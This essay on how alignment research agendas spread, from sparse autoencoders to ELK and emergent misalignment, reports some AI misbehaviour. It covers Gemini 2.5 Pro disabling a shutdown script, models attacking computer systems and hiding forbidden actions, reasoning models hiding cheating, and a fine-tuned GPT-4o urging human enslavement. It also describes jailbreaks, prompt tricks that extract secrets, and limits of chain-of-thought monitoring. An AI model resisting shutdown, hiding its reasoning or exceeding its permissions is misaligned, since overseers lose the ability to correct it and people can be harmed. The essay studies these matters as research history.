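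A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to separate the concepts again. It turns an activation *x* into a much longer list of strengths, *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, nearly all of them zero. It then rebuilds the activation by adding up fixed directions, *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, in proportion to those strengths:

*x̂* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *b* is a constant. Training pushes the rebuilt activation *x̂* close to the original while keeping the number of non-zero strengths low. Researchers then collect passages where one component is strong and try to identify what those passages have in common. One component might respond to question marks, another to mentions of a particular city.

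While the tool was becoming popular, researchers mostly measured its rebuilding error. A low error means that the components together preserve most of the activation, but they may not match the concepts the model uses or be useful in practice.

### The rise of the tool

Chris Olah led the research programme from which much of the field grew. In 2020, his team at OpenAI published *Zoom In*, which argued that researchers could understand an image-recognition network by studying its parts and the "circuits" that connect them. Olah then co-founded Anthropic, where his team applied the approach to language models and studied superposition in small artificial networks.

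But other researchers published results with sparse autoencoders before Anthropic did. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted early results on the Alignment Forum in 2022, which *Sparse Transformer* (2026) cites. In September 2023 Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, who worked outside the large AI companies, reported readable components in small language models. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* followed about three weeks later and examined the components of a one-layer model in much more depth. In May 2024 Anthropic extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, using autoencoders with up to 34 million components.

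The two papers from autumn 2023 come close to the double discoveries that Merton looked for. In a later review of its own work, Google DeepMind's team dated the period from *Towards Monosemanticity*, perhaps because of Anthropic's name, but perhaps because the paper went deeper. There were also complaints about credit for earlier work. *Mechanistic?* (2024), a history of the field's communities, cites the language researcher Shauli Ravfogel, who wrote in 2023 that others had already published many of the claims in a new post, apart from the part about autoencoders, and that the post ignored much of their work.

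Google DeepMind's interpretability team was among the followers. In an early progress update, it credited Anthropic's monthly updates with inspiring the format and said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic science on them. The team soon became a leader itself because it released its autoencoders for others to use. Training a good set takes a lot of computing power, and a student could now start a project without training any. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a ready-made set for its open Gemma 2 models, and another group produced Llama Scope for one of Meta's models. A website called Neuronpedia lets anyone type in a sentence and see which components respond.

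Publication counts show growth but miss much of the activity. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) searched a publication database for "mechanistic interpretability" and found 3 publications from 2022, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024. The field has hundreds of researchers, but many of them publish on forums and company websites. Anthropic's autoencoder papers can't have caused much of the rise in 2023, since the first appeared that October. MATS was already planning to reduce interpretability's share of its projects after the winter of 2023–24. Anthropic's papers therefore probably did more to steer a growing field towards one tool than to cause its growth. Olah's earlier work may have contributed more to the growth, but the counts can't show that.

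### Doubts during the rise

People in the field knew that autoencoders had serious problems while they were still gaining popularity. In 2024, Bushnaq wrote in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that when researchers replace one layer's activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions, the model usually becomes about as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq thought many outsiders didn't realise this, partly because papers reported the damage on a scale that made it look small.

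Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's team, replied that the point seemed true, though the conversion into computing power was hard to do well. He added that nobody knew how to judge an autoencoder's quality, but he guessed that the tool could be useful anyway. So at least one leader had seen the contrary evidence and was open about relying on a guess. A follower who read only the team's papers would have found it harder to tell how much of its commitment rested on evidence.

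Other evidence got less attention. A commenter under Smith and colleagues' 2025 post recalled a 2023 MATS project on a very simple method, which subtracts the average activation for one class of examples from the average for another. The resulting direction worked well for both classifying text and steering a model. The result appeared only as one figure in a longer paper, though the commenter thought in hindsight that it had deserved its own paper. The project had not compared the method with sparse autoencoders, which were just appearing at the time.

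Cascade models predict that some negative evidence will be lost. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier tests of sparse autoencoders on practical tasks and found "surprisingly few negative results". The positive results each examined a single example in detail, and some compared sparse autoencoders with weak alternatives. The shortage of negative results might mean that sparse autoencoders worked well, or that researchers had little reason to write up failures.

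### The tests of early 2025

Smith and colleagues published their comparison of autoencoders with a simpler classifier in March 2025. They chose a task that mattered for safety and had a clear right answer. The task was to detect requests for harmful help, even when they included a "jailbreak", which is text designed to get round a model's safeguards.

The standard tool for this is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results and flags the prompt if the total is high enough. Researchers choose the weights using labelled examples. The team expected a probe that used only a few readable autoencoder components to work better on unfamiliar jailbreaks, because those components might capture only the concepts that matter. A standard probe can use every number in the activation, so it has more chances to pick up accidental patterns in its examples.

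They trained the probes on 4,046 examples from a version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The hardest test had 3,850 examples from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. It also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one asking the model to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

On the hardest test, the linear probe scored a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one more than 99.9 per cent of the time. A probe using a single autoencoder component could not fit the training examples. With about 20 components it fitted them and passed an ordinary test, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar jailbreaks, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap. Linear probes also did worse when they used the rebuilt activations,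 so the autoencoders were losing information that the task needed.

The team acknowledged that the comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders. One component separated harmful from harmless examples very well because it responded to question marks, and only the harmless examples contained questions. The team removed this and similar flaws from the data, which helped the linear probe too. One commenter objected that an autoencoder should find the model's own concepts, which may differ from a human's idea of harmful intent, so predicting whether the model would refuse a request might be a fairer test.

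Smith and colleagues called their results disheartening but not enough on their own to justify a change of direction. They also relied on work by others. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried a wide range of classification tasks the month before and found that autoencoder probes rarely performed best. Other groups had reported poor results when using autoencoders to remove knowledge from models or steer their behaviour, and Apollo Research had found that linear probes were better at detecting deception. However, a group at Anthropic found that autoencoders had a slight advantage in detecting biological misuse. The poor steering result came from the AxBench benchmark. *Methodological disaster zone* mentions a later paper that disputed this result, *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*.

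These results were not all independent of Google DeepMind. According to *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels did their work in Nanda's MATS stream. Counting their paper and the Google DeepMind post as two independent results would therefore overstate the evidence. The results from Apollo Research and AxBench are better evidence that the problem went beyond one group.

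Both of the paper's first authors later worked with the leading teams. Engels was the second author of Google DeepMind's announcement in December 2025. Kantamneni was at Anthropic by May 2026, when *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a different way to interpret activations. Unlike followers in a cascade, these two junior researchers published evidence against a tool that their mentor's team had promoted, and the team used that evidence. This may have been easier because their mentor already had doubts.

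The same results changed some researchers' views much less. Sam Marks, now at Anthropic, replied to Smith and colleagues that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate account of how a model works did have reason to change their views a lot. Marks himself had treated autoencoders as a fancy way of grouping activations, and had argued since at least April 2024 that a rough understanding of models might be enough for safety applications.

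### Google DeepMind's call to change direction

The views of Google DeepMind's team were already known when it announced its "pragmatic" approach in December 2025. It had cut back its basic research on autoencoders in March, and in September Nanda had told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead.

In the announcement, Google DeepMind advised researchers to choose a "proxy task", a problem in today's models that resembles one they expect in more advanced systems, and to try the simplest methods on it first. As an example, the team described an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished some maths problems. The researchers investigated this without examining the network's internals. They read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which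 instruction to prioritise, rather than driven by self-preservation. When they changed the prompt to say that shutting down took priority, the model always complied.

The team claimed only that one more researcher would probably do more good with the pragmatic approach. It could not rule out that complete reverse-engineering would work with more time, and its members disagreed about how much effort curiosity-driven research deserved. The case for switching to the pragmatic approach weakens as more researchers switch, because the older approach becomes more neglected. In a cascade, by contrast, nobody has a reason to stop following when the crowd gets large.

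One commenter asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would pay off within ten years. A defender of the team answered that the vast majority of progress comes in small steps. Another commenter thought that today's models could be misleading stand-ins for future ones. Researchers can sometimes expose a model's secret by starting its answer with words such as "My secret plan is". A more capable model might recognise the trick, so a method that works now could fail when it matters. This commenter preferred to build test models that could recognise such tricks. One author agreed that these models were useful for testing a narrow question, but doubted that open-ended exploration of them would teach researchers much about real systems.

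The comments also contain some evidence for the sceptical view. One person had explained a similar move almost a year earlier in a post called *Why I'm moving from mechanistic to prosaic interpretability*. A long-standing critic, who had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of open safety problems, thanked Nanda for his candour and said "Most people pivot quietly". If so, some researchers had already left unnoticed, and dating the change from Google DeepMind's announcement gives the announcement too much credit.

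### Who followed

Other prominent researchers said within days that they would not follow. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that the older programme was far from dead, citing progress in finding simple circuits that accurately describe what a network does. Gao's post had 168 points on LessWrong and the announcement had 151, though the two totals may come from different dates.

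The computer scientist David Bau gave another reply, *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), at a workshop that month. He recalled that Venice's senators doubled Galileo's salary for a telescope that could spot distant ships. Galileo then pointed it at the sky, for no practical reason, and saw the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo had long been working on the great questions of his time and wasn't idly curious, and Bau revised the text to make this clearer. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* took a third position, arguing that the pragmatic and ambitious camps each got something right and missed something.

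Bau had commented on a draft of Google DeepMind's announcement, so he had plenty of time to consider its reasons, and he still disagreed in public. People in the cascade model never do this. But Bau and Gao are established researchers, and a doctoral student with the same doubts might have kept quiet.

It is harder to tell how many lesser-known researchers changed direction. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh argued against the pragmatic view and reported seeing it more often, but that is one person's impression. Research on sparse autoencoders continued. Three weeks after the announcement, Google DeepMind released a new version of its own interpretability tools (*Announcing Gemma Scope 2*). In February 2026, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true components were known, and the autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of those components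 (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*). Yet in June, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) called the autoencoder a valuable tool in *Circuits Updates* and presented a new version of it, developed in Anthropic's fellowship programme. In October, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) surveyed a literature that by then included uses in document search.

This persistence despite clear public evidence counts against the view that the wave carried little information. Autoencoders may have survived because they are good at some things. Even their critics at Google DeepMind still recommended them for discovering things about a model that nobody had thought to look for. But researchers who had spent two years learning to use autoencoders, and could download them for free, also had practical reasons to carry on.

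### Anthropic's change a year later

On 3 December 2026, almost exactly a year after Google DeepMind's announcement, Anthropic's interpretability team published an announcement of its own. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had historically aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into readable components, but over the past year had moved substantially towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It would also continue basic research on how models think and generalise.

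Lindsey gave several reasons, and much of the evidence was new. One was that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Anthropic had found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another was that AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what the models had been "thinking" at the time. Lindsey's team had put a lot of work into finding out.

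Google DeepMind announced the change first, but in 2025 ideas were passing to it from some of Anthropic's researchers, one of whom announced the change for Anthropic's whole team a year later. The main example in Google DeepMind's announcement was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, by a team of five under Jack Lindsey. Google DeepMind listed Lindsey and Marks among the people who had made its points earlier and influenced its thinking. Both also commented on drafts, as did their Anthropic colleagues Joshua Batson and Wes Gurnee.

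Google DeepMind may also have influenced Anthropic. In a companion to its announcement, Google DeepMind proposed a "science of misalignment", which would work out why a model had taken a harmful action. Anthropic's team now does much the same thing. Lindsey's phrase "over the past year" also places much of the shift after Google DeepMind's announcement, which may have made it easier for colleagues to give up the older goal. But Anthropic's models had just been involved in serious incidents in 2026, and the company would have wanted to know why, whatever a competitor had written. Those incidents probably explain much of the urgency in its announcement. Most likely, both teams were responding to more capable models and to the limits of their older methods, and were talking to each other throughout.

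A newcomer should therefore not count the two announcements as independent opinions in favour of practical work. If the teams' judgements had a correlation of 0.5, for example, their two opinions would count as about 1.3 independent ones (2 / (1 + 0.5)). Anthropic's agreement still adds some support, because the team had another year of evidence and could have reached a different conclusion.

### The Jacobian lens

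A smaller case from 2026 shows how fast other researchers can now take up a leading team's idea. According to *Anthropic's New Paper* (2026), Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens on 6 July as a way to see, with little compute, which concepts a model represents internally but doesn't state in its output.

The last step of a language model turns the final layer's activation into a score for every word it might produce next. An older tool, the logit lens, applies that step to an activation *h* from an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there:

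scores = *U* · norm(*h*)

Here norm rescales the activation and *U* converts it into scores. This works badly if earlier layers represent words differently from the final one. The Jacobian lens first multiplies the activation by a matrix *J*:

scores = *U* · norm(*Jh*)

The matrix estimates how a small change in the earlier activation would change the final one, on average across many positions in many texts. It therefore converts the earlier layer's representations into the form the final layer uses.

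Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains an Anthropic experiment in which researchers interfered with the concept of Spanish that the lens had found inside Claude as it processed a Spanish passage. When a task required Claude to reason about the language, it answered "Victor Hugo", a French author. But when it only had to continue the passage, it still wrote good Spanish. The model seems to use one representation of the language for reasoning about it and another for writing in it.

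Anthropic published code with the paper, and others soon built on it. One download page, *Jacobian Lens*, offers ready-made lenses for several open models. Another page of the same name has versions aimed at different layers, and includes code that fits a lens using only 100 text prompts. *Anthropic's J-Lens a research engineer's analysis* found that monitoring a model with the lens adds almost no overhead while the model is writing, if the monitor looks for a small set of words.

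Other researchers changed the method itself. A version called the R-lens calculates the matrix differently to make the lens more accurate in early layers. By October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) had combined that improvement with their own in the J++ lens, described in *Circuits Updates*. The original lens gives every position in a text equal weight, although some contribute mostly noise. The J++ lens sorts activations into groups, fits a matrix to each, and learns to discard the groups that give poor readings. It still produces one matrix per layer, so anyone using the original can swap it in. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning better than either earlier lens.

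Some of the follow-up work was critical. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* compared the new lens with the logit lens on two small, old models. The new lens did worse on all 11 layers tested in the smaller model and on 22 of 23 in the larger, and was only slightly better on the remaining layer. This suggests that the method has limits, though it doesn't refute Anthropic's results on far larger models. Anthropic also invited criticism by asking for the public assessment that became *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*.

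The followers checked Anthropic's work rather than simply trusting it. Within months they had reproduced the method, found a case where it failed, and made improvements, one of which Anthropic had adopted. They could do this because testing the lens takes only an open model and some free code. A student deciding whether reverse-engineering will matter in five years has no such test. Anthropic's name probably helped people notice the lens, but the free code was available from the start, so nobody can say whether the name or the code mattered more. The J++ lens also came from a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme, so Anthropic helped create some of its own followers.

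### How the four views fare

The view that leaders start waves carrying little information fits the rise of sparse autoencoders better than the retreat from them. In 2023 and 2024, many people adopted the tool before anyone had shown that it beat simple alternatives, and some evidence for those alternatives wasn't visible. But leaders and followers could both see the early results, and several groups had the idea independently. The retreat came after tests that anyone could read, and prominent people who disagreed said so.

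When Google DeepMind's team moved away from autoencoders in 2025, it published its experiments and explained how much weight they deserved, so researchers who followed it were fairly well informed. Those who had followed the team towards autoencoders a year earlier had much less to go on. The team's status was probably similar in both years, so a newcomer could not have used it to distinguish the two decisions.

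The sceptic is right about several of the supposed turning points. Others published results with autoencoders before Anthropic, and at least one researcher announced a more practical approach before Google DeepMind did. More capable models, a common cause, explain much of why both teams changed direction, but less of why so many people chose autoencoders in 2023. The Alignment Forum post had been public for most of a year by then, and researchers took up the method in large numbers only after Anthropic's larger and more persuasive study.

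Free tools, fellowships and jobs appear throughout this history, so the view that leaders steer research through practical support is hard to dismiss and hard to test. Money has also gone beyond the two leading teams. In November 2026, The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* that OpenAI had discussed buying or working with Goodfire, an interpretability company. OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in the research of Nick Cammarata, who had worked with Olah on the original circuits papers.

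## Other alignment agendas that spread or failed to spread

Interpretability grew quickly and had famous researchers near its start, as many successful topics do. Of five other alignment agendas launched from 2014 to 2025, some came from famous researchers, but few people took them up.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* helps to compare alignment agendas by listing the papers and posts that appeared under each of about 70 in the year to 30 November 2025. The counts are rough because the compilers spent only about two hours on each entry and put some works under several agendas. The counts also can't be used to measure growth over time. According to its *Methodology* page, the review had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, partly because the compilers had looked harder. For scale, the entry for sparse autoencoders and similar tools lists 44 works.

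### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016) described five problems that could lead a machine learning system to cause harm by accident, and illustrated them with a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase to clean faster (a side effect), or hide a mess to earn its reward (reward hacking). Its owners might be able to check its work only rarely (scalable oversight). It might try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (unsafe exploration), or apply habits learned in an office to a factory, where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

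Researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Google and OpenAI publicised. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) wrote that most earlier discussion of AI risk had been hypothetical, and he wanted to ground it in real machine learning research. The paper claimed that researchers could start experiments on the problems it described immediately. According to OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), some of them were already going into OpenAI Gym, a toolkit for testing AI agents.

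The list of authors looks even more impressive today than it did in 2016. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah have since helped found Anthropic, which Amodei runs, and Paul Christiano has founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Anyone who attributes the paper's success to its authors' fame may be thinking of these later careers, although their employers were already prestigious in 2016.

In *A Summary of Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Sodhani (2018) wrote that the paper was still one of the most important pieces on AI safety two years after its publication. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) calls the paper's list of problems a "commonly cited taxonomy", but tests three of the problems against real cases and finds aspects that such frameworks neglect.

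The five problems did not spread equally. Arb Research found at least seven works from a single year with "reward hacking" or "reward hacks" in the title, and five with "scalable oversight". It listed no separate agenda for side effects or safe exploration. All five had the same famous backers and were launched together, so the backers' status can't explain the difference.

Amodei and colleagues suggested a better explanation, which was that side effects and reward hacking had received little study because simple AI systems rarely showed them. They expected both to matter more as systems improved. By 2025, researchers could watch language models cheat on their training tasks, and work on reward hacking grew. The prediction was only half right, though, because work on side effects did not grow in the same way.

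### Eliciting Latent Knowledge

In December 2021, ARC published a report on a problem it called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond, and a thief steals the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. The system may know that the diamond is gone, but a person watching the video sees nothing wrong. The problem is how to train the system to report what it knows when people can only reward answers that look right to them.

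The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for solutions. Entrants proposed a training method, and ARC looked for a counterexample, which was a conceivable AI system that would pass the training and still give false answers. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* allowed it to publish a counterexample to a popular idea, which all later entries then had to overcome. People could take part without a computer, but they had no experiment to test whether an idea worked, so they had to rely on ARC's judgement.

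The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reported 30 proposals from 25 people, and $70,000 in prizes. By the end of the contest, ARC had received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. An earlier contest, the AI Alignment Prize, drew only 99 entries over four rounds between 2017 and 2019, falling from 40 in the first to 10 in the last. Its organisers thought that a lack of prestige had put people off. ARC's prestige may explain why its contest drew more entries, but the field had also grown by 2022, and ARC was offering a lot of money.

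Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, entered proposals that would have won $15,000 if he had not been on ARC's board. He estimated that he had spent 20 to 30 hours on them, and said they weren't solutions he would be excited about. A LessWrong moderator later guessed that the community had put hundreds of hours into the problem, but knew of no proposal that anyone had judged especially promising.

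ARC kept working on ELK, and in 2022 it published a paper on a mathematical question it considered central to the problem. This grew into work on "heuristic explanations", which are formal accounts of why a network behaves as it does. ARC hopes they will predict rare failures that ordinary testing would miss. Arb Research lists five works on them in 2025, including a critique of ARC's agenda, and estimates that one to ten people work on the topic.

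Other researchers took up ARC's question in a form they could test. For example, some train a language model to keep a secret and then try to extract it. Arb Research lists nine works on extracting latent knowledge from models and estimates that 20 to 40 people do such research. The question therefore seems to have spread further than ARC's way of answering it. But ARC may have had little influence on some of these researchers, because anyone worried about deceptive models has reason to look for what those models are hiding.

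The contest may have been better at finding people than solutions. Sam Marks, who won the largest prize in the first round, later worked at Anthropic on detecting hidden objectives in models. Jacob Hilton, who won one prize alone and shared another, is now a leading researcher in ARC's line of work. Both might have gone into alignment research without the contest, and they are only two of the eight people who won prizes in that round.

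### Agent foundations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set out its main technical agenda in 2014 and later named it agent foundations. MIRI aimed to work out mathematically what an ideal reasoner would be like before anyone built a powerful reasoner. One problem was how an agent that is part of the world it reasons about should make decisions. Another was how an agent could be sure that an improved version of itself would keep its goals.

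MIRI had high status among alignment researchers, many of whom first heard of the problem from its writings. But its agenda remained small. Arb Research lists ten works on agent foundations in 2025 and four on self-modifying agents. A related mathematical agenda has six works and about three people.

In a reply to John Wentworth, a theorist whom MIRI had once supported blamed MIRI's admission of defeat for putting many people off such work. The theorist also thought that MIRI's pessimism demotivated people, and argued that they might as well assume MIRI was wrong, since everyone was doomed if it was right. According to the wiki page *Technical AI Safety Research*, MIRI concluded in 2024 that alignment research was "extremely unlikely to succeed in time" unless governments acted to slow AI development.

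If the theorist is right, leaders can end work on a topic as well as start it. But MIRI was pessimistic about alignment research in general, and many people still went on to study the alignment of language models. Anyone who left theory because of MIRI's verdict and moved to language models accepted its pessimism about theory but not about alignment research in general. Perhaps they trusted MIRI more about its own speciality, or perhaps they already doubted the theory and MIRI's retreat gave them a respectable reason to leave.

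The agenda may have stayed small for other reasons. The same theorist thought that MIRI had engaged too little with earlier research and was poorly organised. Another commenter pointed out that theorists have no reliable way to tell whether an elegant result brings them closer to a safe system. Language models were also becoming much more capable, which gave researchers something to run experiments on.

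Newcomers also had few ways to get started. A physics doctoral student interested in the harder theoretical problems wrote that they had no concrete research ideas but would happily work as someone's underpaid assistant while learning. Their only lead was to apply to MATS, which they feared would steer them towards easier problems. The student lacked a mentor, but had not been put off by anyone's pessimism.

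Nobody seems to have counted how many people worked on agent foundations before and after MIRI changed its mind. Even if the number fell, the effect of MIRI's pessimism would be hard to separate from that of better language models, because both came around the same time.

### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that training OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code made it misbehave in conversations that had nothing to do with code. In each of the 6,000 training examples, it answered a request for code with code that contained a security flaw, without telling the user. After training, it wrote that AI should enslave humans, and advised someone tired of their husband to consider hiring a hitman. It gave such answers 20 per cent of the time on a set of selected questions, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared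 when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

The senior author, Owain Evans, was well known in the field, but most of the team came from small organisations and universities. The team had a grant from Open Philanthropy and free computing credits from OpenAI. Before publishing, it surveyed experts and found that they did not expect the result.

The team released its data and code, and two of its members soon published *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, a list of ideas for others to try. Comments on the list show how easily outsiders could join in. One commenter had borrowed a powerful chip from a friend for a few weeks, and had already found that a smaller model misbehaved about a third as often as a larger one. Another repeated the training on one of Google's models, asked each question five times and saw no misbehaviour. Someone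 replied that five tries might be too few, because some models misbehaved only about 5 per cent of the time. At that rate, five tries at a question would show no misbehaviour 77 per cent of the time.

Better-known teams then followed. In June 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues, a group that included Neel Nanda and another Google DeepMind researcher, produced the effect in a model with half a billion parameters. The open model in the original study had 32 billion, so the experiment now needed much less computing power. According to the post *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, the original result had exposed an alarming gap in researchers' understanding and gave them a measurable behaviour to study. OpenAI's researchers found the effect in other kinds of training (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*).

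In this case, the leading laboratories followed a smaller group. The laboratories' interest probably drew more attention to the topic, so status may have helped the wave grow even though it did not start it. Arb Research counts 17 works in the first year, including the original paper. At least three of the other 16 were written partly by the original authors. By mid-2026, the original paper's page on the MATS website listed 127 citations.

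Money also helped. A commenter on the list of open problems urged people to apply to Open Philanthropy's call for proposals, and Arb Research estimates that the funder has spent more than $1 million on the topic. But the call covered many areas of AI safety, so it doesn't explain why people chose this one.

A year after the first report, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, reviewed the follow-up research. Other groups had produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and careless advice about extreme sports. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, 2026) gives a partial explanation by showing that a model learns to be harmful in general more easily than in only one narrow way.

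Researchers have also criticised the result. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds it much more brittle than earlier work implied. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, largely because they differed in length from the bad ones. Evaluation prompts also differ widely in how much misalignment they reveal, and *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) traces some of this variation to the model's state before the harmful training. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that attempts to explain the effect have relied too narrowly on interpretability tools.

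*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) still uses the original eight questions to compare 104 versions of various models. It finds that the questions measure the overall amount of misbehaviour well but miss about 40 per cent of the variation in the kind of misbehaviour. Researchers who use the same questions can all miss the same things, even when nobody is deferring to a leader.

### Keeping models' reasoning readable

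Many recent language models write out their reasoning before answering. In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers could read this text to catch a model planning something harmful. They called the opportunity fragile, because further training could make the text misleading or unreadable, and new kinds of model might not reason in words. They urged developers to consider how their decisions would affect this opportunity.

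Few alignment papers have had support as prominent as this one. It had 41 authors, 22 of them from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, two of the best-known scientists in AI, endorsed it.

But work on the topic was already under way. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers had reported that they could catch a model cheating by reading its reasoning, and that penalising the model for the thoughts it wrote down could teach it to hide them. Bowen Baker, the lead author of that research, also co-wrote the joint paper. Arb Research lists 17 works on monitoring reasoning in 2025, several of them from before July. The topic depended on models that reason in text, which had become widely available less than a year before, so these models are a plausible common cause of both the joint paper and the other work.

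Later researchers used the paper's framing. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) sets out what developers would need to show before relying on this kind of monitoring, including that a model can't cause a catastrophe without reasoning in text. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) quotes the phrase "fragile opportunity" and reports that extra training can make a model's reasoning more informative. Its authors don't yet know whether the improvement survives further training. They note that recent models can do more without written reasoning, which casts doubt on the approach.

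Many of the 41 authors work together, so their signatures count for far less than 41 independent opinions, but they may be more useful for coordination. A company might gain an advantage by training its models in a way that makes their reasoning unreadable, and would be more willing to hold back if it expected its competitors to hold back too. A joint paper by researchers from competing companies gives each some reason to expect this, although it doesn't bind any of them. To tell whether the paper led companies to hold back, one would have to know which training methods they considered and rejected, which a count of later papers can't show.

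### Are there any new agendas?

After ELK appeared, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that alignment had an explosion of new research groups but "basically no new agendas". The commenter thought nearly all the agendas on a recent list were at least five years old, although some had changed form. For example, the commenter saw ELK as a new version of Christiano's earlier work on scalable oversight, one of the five problems in the 2016 paper he co-wrote.

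A reply suggested several reasons. Newcomers might be too modest to propose their own agendas, or the first people to enter the field might have been unusually talented. It might also be easier to join an existing agenda than to start one, and the first researchers had none to join. That would give early leaders lasting influence even if they were no better than the people who came later, because they defined the problems when there was little competition and newcomers then chose from those problems.

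The claim is hard to test because almost any agenda can count as a variation on an older one. For example, readable reasoning could be a form of scalable oversight, since both are about supervising systems that people can't fully check. But researchers could not have planned the experiments of 2025 in 2016, when no language models reasoned in text. Arb Research describes emergent misalignment as a new agenda, which seems right because it began with a result that experts did not expect.

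The agendas may also depend less on individual leaders than they used to. According to *Methodology*, those in the 2025 review were "less charisma-based" than the previous year's and had more to do with types of solution. This could partly reflect how the compilers sorted them.

### Comparing the launches

| Launch | Who backed it | Could outsiders test ideas cheaply? | Follow-up listed for 2025 |
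|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations (2014) | MIRI, a pioneer of the field | No | 10 works |
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) | Researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities | Some, using simple simulated agents | At least 7 works on reward hacking, no separate agenda for side effects |
| ELK (2021) | ARC, with $274,000 in prizes | Not in the original contest | 5 works on ARC's approach, 9 on extracting knowledge from models |
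| Emergent misalignment (February 2025) | A smaller group with one well-known member | Yes | 17 works, including the original |
| Readable reasoning (July 2025) | 41 authors, many from leading companies | Yes, with open models | 17 works, several from before the launch |

Prominent people backed four of these launches. Two of them, agent foundations and ELK, have little follow-up on their original approach today. A third, the 2016 paper, had a lasting influence on research into some of its problems and much less on others. The fourth joined a topic that was already growing. Emergent misalignment, which had the least prominent backers, is the clearest case of a wave that began with the launch.

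The availability of easy experiments fits the pattern better than researchers' status does. Both topics with 17 works had such experiments, and ELK attracted more people once they could test ideas on real models. An experiment that anyone can repeat lets a newcomer get a result without first trusting the leader. It also makes a paper easier to write, and Wentworth worried about people being drawn to topics for reasons like this.

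The counts put the older launches at a disadvantage, though, because they cover 2025, the year emergent misalignment and the joint paper appeared, which was four years after ELK and eleven after MIRI's agenda. In its first few months, ELK drew 197 proposals, far more than the 17 works on emergent misalignment. Most took much less work than a paper, but a count of participants in early 2022 would have made ELK look like a great success. Its backers' prestige and money did produce a wave of interest, which faded after the contest.

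The field has also grown, by about 20 per cent a year according to *Methodology*. At that rate it would have roughly doubled from 2021 to 2025, so an equally appealing launch would have attracted about twice as many people. The size of the field is uncertain, however. One reader of *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) thought it had missed dozens of organisations.

Five cases would be too few to show why some agendas spread, even if the counts were perfect. If two of five launches take off and luck alone decides which, there is a one in ten chance that they will be the two with the cheapest experiments. Those two are also the most recent and the only ones that began with modern language models, so all three features fit the results equally well.

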